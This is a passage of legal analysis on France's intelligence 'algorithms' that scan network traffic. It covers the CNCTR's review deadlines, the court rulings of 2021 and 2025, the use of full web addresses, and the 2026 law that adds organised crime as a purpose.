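Under the law of 30 July 2021, if the Prime Minister authorises any technique within France against the CNCTR's opinion, the commission's president must refer the case to the Conseil d'État at once. The Conseil d'État has 24 hours to rule, and the services must wait for the ruling unless the Prime Minister invokes a justified emergency. Parliament went further than the judges had required by also applying this rule to the launch of an algorithm.

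But it applied only when the CNCTR objected. The Conseil d'État's advice on the 2026 bill, *Avis sur un projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), explained that silence still counted as an opinion once the original deadline of 24 or 72 hours had passed, and that the services could then carry out the authorisation without any referral. The CNCTR had told the government that these deadlines did not suit algorithms and that it did not meet them in practice. An algorithm could therefore, at least in theory, start without approval from an independent body.

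The government's bill gave the CNCTR seven days to issue an opinion, and only on first requests that used web addresses. The CNCTR wanted more time, the Conseil d'État supported it, and Parliament adopted the CNCTR's figures in the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026). The full CNCTR must now examine every first request, with or without web addresses. If it gives no opinion in time, the Prime Minister can still authorise the algorithm, but nobody can run it until the Conseil d'État has ruled.

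| Request | Time for the CNCTR's opinion | If the opinion is unfavourable | If there is no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authorisation | 30 days | Waits for a ruling | Waits for a ruling |
| First authorisation, with web addresses | 45 days | Waits for a ruling | Waits for a ruling |
| Renewal | 7 days | Waits for a ruling | Can probably go ahead |
| Identification after an alert | 24 or 72 hours | Waits for a ruling, except in an emergency | Can probably go ahead |

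This is probable rather than certain because the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* does not say what silence means in those two cases. For renewals, it sets only the seven-day deadline, and the clause that blocks execution refers only to the 30- and 45-day deadlines. The rest of the procedure follows the Code's general rules, under which silence counts as an opinion, so the natural reading is that a renewal can proceed. One could object that Parliament can't have meant to protect only the first authorisation, but the text offers little support for that view.

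The first authorisation lasts two months and each renewal up to four, so an algorithm that runs for five years needs at least fifteen renewals. Each renewal request comes with an account of past alerts. Seven days may be enough for the commission to read this account, and it can inspect the program at any time. But if the commission runs out of time, the safeguard that Parliament added in 2026 does not apply.

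The blocking clause may also have a practical weakness. It sends the case to the Conseil d'État under the 24-hour procedure created in 2021, so the judges could have one day to examine a program that the CNCTR had not managed to assess in 45 days.

### Measured against the CJEU's standard

EU law still seems to apply to the algorithms. In 2018 the Conseil d'État distinguished techniques that operators must carry out, which the 2002 directive covers, from those that the state runs itself without imposing obligations on operators. Under the 2026 text, only a service of the Prime Minister may run the algorithms, so the government could argue that they now fall outside the directive. That argument looks weak because the data still come from the operators' networks, operators still do physical work for the system, and the CJEU applied the directive in 2020 to orders to hand data over to the state.

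If EU law does apply, the process for approving a first authorisation now meets the CJEU's requirement for binding review. Either an independent commission must agree or a court must decide, and the Prime Minister cannot cite urgency to act before then.

Whether an unanswered renewal satisfies paragraph 179 depends on how one reads that paragraph. If it requires only that a court *can* review the algorithm, as the judges held in 2021, the renewal satisfies it, because the CNCTR can still go to the Conseil d'État later. On a stricter reading it does not, since each renewal is a new decision to go on scanning everyone's data. The stricter reading has gained some support since the 2021 decision. In its advice on the 2026 bill, the Conseil d'État cited *Big Brother Watch*, a May 2021 ruling of the European Court of Human Rights, as requiring prior control of bulk interception by an independent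 authority with binding powers.

The gap is hardest to defend for identification requests, because the 2021 decision required a binding check before identification. An unfavourable opinion from the CNCTR now provides that check, and both courts accept exceptions for real emergencies, but there is no binding check if the CNCTR does not respond. There is no public sign that the CNCTR misses its deadlines for these requests, which are much simpler than a new algorithm, so the defect may never have had any effect. Parliament could remove the defect by extending the blocking clause to identification requests on which the CNCTR gives no opinion.

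The 2026 text requires the Prime Minister or a delegate to sign each identification, but it does not require a human to re-examine an alert. The criteria must be "relevant" and suited to the purpose, but the text sets no test of reliability and leaves the CNCTR to judge the account of past alerts.

Notification is the weakest part. Suppose the service that identified the student in Lille, whom the algorithm flagged while she was researching her thesis, never contacts her and deletes her file sixty days later, as it must. (The 2026 text no longer contains the original exception for serious evidence of a threat.) Under paragraph 191, somebody should now tell her, unless that would endanger the service's work. The service could argue that it would, because a letter might reveal which behaviour triggers the alert. That argument would apply for as long as the algorithm runs, and the services can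 keep renewing the algorithm.

A person who suspects that she is under surveillance can complain to the CNCTR, which will check and tell her only that it has checked. She can then go to the specialised panel of the Conseil d'État. If the panel finds that the services broke the law, it will tell her so without giving any secret details, and it can cancel the authorisation and order the data destroyed. If the services acted lawfully or never watched her, it will say only that it found nothing unlawful.

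## Which data and which threats the algorithms may cover

The CNCTR and the Conseil d'État can hold an algorithm only to the limits that Parliament has written. Two of the 2015 limits were that the program could use only connection data and could look only for terrorist threats. Parliament has since loosened both. La Quadrature du Net objected in 2021 and again in 2025, pointing out that the Conseil constitutionnel had relied on these limits when it accepted the technique.

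### What a web address gives away

With a telephone, the line between connection data and content is fairly clean, because the number dialled is on one side of it and the conversation on the other. A web address straddles the line. Suppose the student in Lille from the invented case above is searching a library's website, and her browser requests this address, also invented:

`bibliotheque.example/theses/propaganda?search=online+recruitment`

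Everything before the first slash is the name of the site, which her device uses to find the server. The path, `/theses/propaganda`, identifies the page she wants. The words she typed into the search box come after the question mark.

The site name shows only that she used a library, but the full address shows that she is interested in how groups recruit online, and could easily mislead an analyst about why. The CNCTR calls such data "mixed" because, as Jourda explains, part of a full address concerns the routing of a communication, like ordinary connection data, and part refers to what people wrote to each other or looked up. In 2015 the Conseil constitutionnel held that the algorithms' data could never include content of that kind.

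Cutting every address at the first slash would not remove everything revealing, because the site name can reveal a good deal by itself, as when the site is about one particular illness. The rest of the address can be revealing whether or not it contains readable words. Levain (2025), in *Contribution extérieure sur la loi*, a brief for La Quadrature du Net, gave two real examples: a newspaper address that spells out the article's headline, and a YouTube address ending in random characters that mean nothing until somebody opens it and sees the video. A program therefore can't protect readers by skipping only the parts that contain readable words.

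In May 2026, the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement rejected splitting addresses. In the passage Jourda quotes, it called a split technically impracticable and likely to remove most of the system's usefulness. The point about usefulness is a good one, because propaganda videos often sit on the same platforms as cooking videos. A rule based on the site name would flag millions of people, whereas a rule based on the full address could single out one video. But to apply the narrower rule, the program has to examine which pages everyone else is reading too.

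It can do that only if it can see the full addresses, which an operator cannot see on most of the web. When a site uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, the browser encrypts the path and the search words before they leave the device. The operator still sees the server's numerical address, the time and the amount of data. It usually sees the site's name too, because browsers normally send it unencrypted when they open a connection, though a newer standard hides it. In the library example, the operator could report the visit but not the page or the search.

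The *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* allows algorithms to use full addresses without specifying how to obtain them. The algorithms could work on traffic that is still unencrypted. They could also run where the encryption ends, on the servers of a site or its hosting company, since the law covers data crossing the networks of hosting companies as well as telecom operators. A far more drastic method would be to defeat the encryption across a whole network. Depending on the method, the new power could reach a small share of web traffic or nearly everything that a cooperating host handles.

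### Permanence and web addresses in 2021

The limits have changed as follows:

| Date | Data | Purposes | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of 24 July 2015 | Connection data | Terrorism | End of 2018, later moved to the end of 2021 |
| Law of 30 July 2021 | Full web addresses added | Terrorism | None |
| Law of 25 July 2024 | Unchanged | Foreign interference and national defence added | 1 July 2028 for the added purposes |
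| Ruling of 12 June 2025 | Full web addresses removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Law of 16 August 2026 | Three categories of full web address added | Organised crime added | 1 July 2029 for everything except terrorism |

Parliament twice postponed the expiry date that Le Drian had announced in 2015, then abolished it in July 2021, in the same law that let the algorithms use full web addresses. Jourda attributes the addition of addresses to the growth of digital habits and the prospect of using algorithms for new purposes, such as detecting cyberattacks. The second reason was strange, because the technique was then confined to terrorism, but it foreshadowed the purposes that Parliament added three years later.

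La Quadrature du Net's *Contribution extérieure auprès du Conseil Constitutionnel dans l'affaire n° 2021-822 DC* (2021) collected earlier official warnings against the use of full addresses. In opinions on a draft decree, the CNIL and the CNCTR had both ruled out full access to addresses. The parliamentary delegation, which in 2026 would defend the use of addresses, had cautioned that using them amounted to automated processing of data that partly revealed the content of communications. The Senate's law committee had noted that the Conseil constitutionnel had so far allowed the services to collect content only from individuals, not to process it in bulk.

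The association sent its brief on 27 July 2021, three days before the law's promulgation. It argued that reading everybody's addresses breached the secrecy of correspondence, because the Conseil had accepted intrusions into content only when they were targeted. It also complained that Parliament had ignored the CJEU's judgment of the previous year. Nothing confined the algorithms to periods of serious and current threat, although another article of the same law required the Prime Minister to establish such a threat before ordering operators to store connection data. That comparison is hard to rebut, but the brief was less fair in alleging that there was no effective review at all, since the same law referred authorisations to the Conseil d'État when they went against the CNCTR's opinion.

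Another objection concerned a change of wording. The 2015 Act let the state impose programs on the operators' networks, while the 2021 version authorised processing "on the data passing through" those networks. According to the CNIL, whose opinion the brief quotes, the ministry had decided to copy the traffic and send it to a state facility, where central programs would examine it. The CNIL understood this to cover data on every phone call and internet connection in France, and wanted the law to describe the arrangement, but Parliament left it out. The association feared that the services might then keep the copied traffic for up to five years under a separate provision on research and development. The 2026 article partly addresses that fear by requiring data that trigger no alert to be destroyed immediately, but it still does not describe the copying.

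The Conseil constitutionnel addressed none of this when it took a case on the 2021 law. It ruled on other provisions, including restrictions on people who had served sentences for terrorism. The case number on the association's brief shows that the law was referred to the Conseil, although Jourda writes that it was not. Her point still holds for the algorithms. Levain likewise told the Conseil in May 2025 that the technique had not undergone constitutional review since the 2021 changes.

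The 2024 extension therefore went unreviewed as well. The law of 25 July 2024 let the services use algorithms to detect foreign interference and threats to national defence. It did not change which data the algorithms could use, so full addresses, which Parliament had already allowed for detecting terrorist threats, became available for both new purposes. In a later brief, La Quadrature du Net objected that Parliament kept extending a technique that nobody had publicly shown to be useful.

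### The drug trafficking law and the ruling of 12 June 2025

Parliament tried to add organised crime to the threats covered less than a year later, in Article 15 of a law against drug trafficking. Members of parliament referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, and Levain sent it the association's brief on 27 May 2025.

The brief's procedural argument mattered as much as any of its others. The provision covering addresses had been in force for nearly four years, and in such cases the Conseil normally reviews only the new law. But since a 1985 ruling on a state of emergency in New Caledonia, it has also been willing to review an existing law when a new one amends it, adds to it or affects its scope. Levain argued that Parliament had opened the whole algorithm article to review by amending it to add a purpose.

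The brief then made five objections to it:

- The article did not confine the algorithms to a serious threat to national security that was current or foreseeable, as the CJEU required.
- Organised crime covered far more situations and people than terrorism, the only purpose the Conseil had approved.
- The few official evaluations had not shown that the technique was necessary.
- Full web addresses could reveal the content of communications.
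- The law did not describe the copying of traffic to a central state system.

On 12 June the Conseil struck out Article 15, which would have added another purpose for the algorithms, and the words already in force that let them use full addresses (decision 2025-885 DC, paragraphs 127 and 128). According to Jourda's summary, the Conseil found that processing addresses allowed large-scale analysis of data liable to reveal the content of correspondence, and that Parliament had not regulated their use tightly enough. The Syndicat des avocats de France (2025), a lawyers' union, listed the use of black boxes among the measures struck out, but the algorithms could still be used against terrorism and foreign interference and for national defence, on connection data alone.

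The Conseil agreed with the brief about the addresses and reviewed the existing law, as the brief had requested. Its ruling gives the brief much less support on organised crime. If Jourda's summary is complete, the Conseil struck down the new purpose because it would have extended a technique that relied on badly regulated addresses. In that case, the Conseil left open whether drug trafficking can justify scanning a network, and Parliament could try again with tighter wording.

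It is difficult to say how much credit La Quadrature du Net deserves for the ruling. It could not have brought the case, and opposition MPs, in an amendment to the 2026 bill, describe the ruling as following their own referral. (They also write that the government tried to add full addresses in 2025, but the addresses had been in the Code since 2021.) The CNIL and the CNCTR had raised the objection about content before the association did, and the Conseil can identify a constitutional defect on its own. The association's brief may have influenced the judges, but their reaching the same conclusion is weak evidence that it did.

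### The addresses allowed since 2026

The government tried again on 8 April 2026, in Article 18 of a bill updating the military planning law. Article 18 became Article 32 of the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026*. Parliament again allowed full addresses, but only when they are strictly necessary to detect the threat, and each renewal request must justify them afresh. The algorithm's criteria can include an address only if it meets one of three descriptions, which Jourda illustrates:

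| Permitted address | Jourda's example |
|---|---|
| It leads to a resource whose subject relates to the threat | Pages on a terrorist group's website |
| It leads to a resource that there are "serious reasons" to think people use for the threat | Search-engine queries containing revealing keywords |
| It has technical characteristics likely to reveal the threat | Features specific to a method of cyberattack |

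These conditions restrict what an algorithm may look for but do little to limit the data it has to examine. The new article largely corrects the 2021 text if the fault was that Parliament had set no limits on the use of addresses, but much less so if the fault was large-scale analysis of data that reveal content. Jourda, who supported the change, described the bill only as an attempt to draw the consequences of the ruling.

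The "serious reasons" wording is the most worrying for ordinary readers. It seems to describe places, such as a forum that recruiters are known to use, and is reasonable for those. A search engine is not a terrorist resource, so Jourda's example fits the wording only if each query counts as a separate resource. On that reading, the program can monitor what people look up. If "online recruitment" were a keyword, the student in Lille would match the criterion as well as a recruiter would. A second condition, such as contact with a known account, would reduce mistakes, but the article does not require one.

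Green MPs objected instead to the wording on technical characteristics. *Amendement n°CL21*, by Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, called it particularly broad and a continuation of the system the Conseil had struck down. The amendment failed. Jourda's cyberattack example is the least intrusive of her three, since a pattern typical of malicious software reveals little about what anybody is reading. But the Greens had a point about the drafting, because nothing in the article limits this category to cyberattacks.

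### Organised crime, and terrorism alone from 2029

The new organised crime purpose covers only offences that are punishable by ten years in prison and involve trafficking in drugs, weapons or explosives, importing or exporting these goods, or laundering or handling the proceeds. It excludes other organised crime, such as burglary gangs. Jourda notes that the wording is almost identical to the version Parliament had passed in 2025. Her committee, which had adopted similar provisions before, approved both the addresses and the new purpose.

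Green MPs proposed a fallback amendment that would have kept organised crime off the list and left the other three purposes in place. They objected that the bill was supposed to be about military planning. EU law provides a stronger objection, because the CJEU allows automated analysis only for serious threats to national security. The Conseil d'État had treated organised crime as such a threat in 2021, but in April 2022, in an Irish case about stored phone data, the CJEU held that even particularly serious crime does not qualify. La Quadrature du Net's first objection from 2025 is therefore strongest against the use of algorithms for organised crime, and the narrower list of offences does not remove it.

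From 1 July 2029 the algorithms will once more be limited to terrorism, unless Parliament changes the law again. The purposes added in 2024 will then have lasted a year longer than planned. The algorithms will still be able to use full web addresses against terrorism, with no expiry date. The government must report to Parliament on the other three purposes by 1 January 2029 and give the parliamentary delegation a version that presents the algorithms themselves. The article also required a report on foreign interference and national defence before 1 July 2026, but the law was promulgated six weeks after that date.

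Parliament has so far postponed or abolished every expiry date it has set for this technique, so the one in 2029 is more likely to prompt another debate than to end its use.

The Conseil constitutionnel ruled on the new law on 6 August 2026 (decision 2026-907 DC). Article 32 survived intact, since the published text carries no note of any words struck from it. The Conseil may not have reviewed the article, however, because it does not have to examine every article of a law that comes before it. If it did not, a party to a lawsuit can still contest Article 32 through a priority question of constitutionality, the procedure for challenging a law already in force. An express ruling that the article is constitutional would largely protect it from further challenge.
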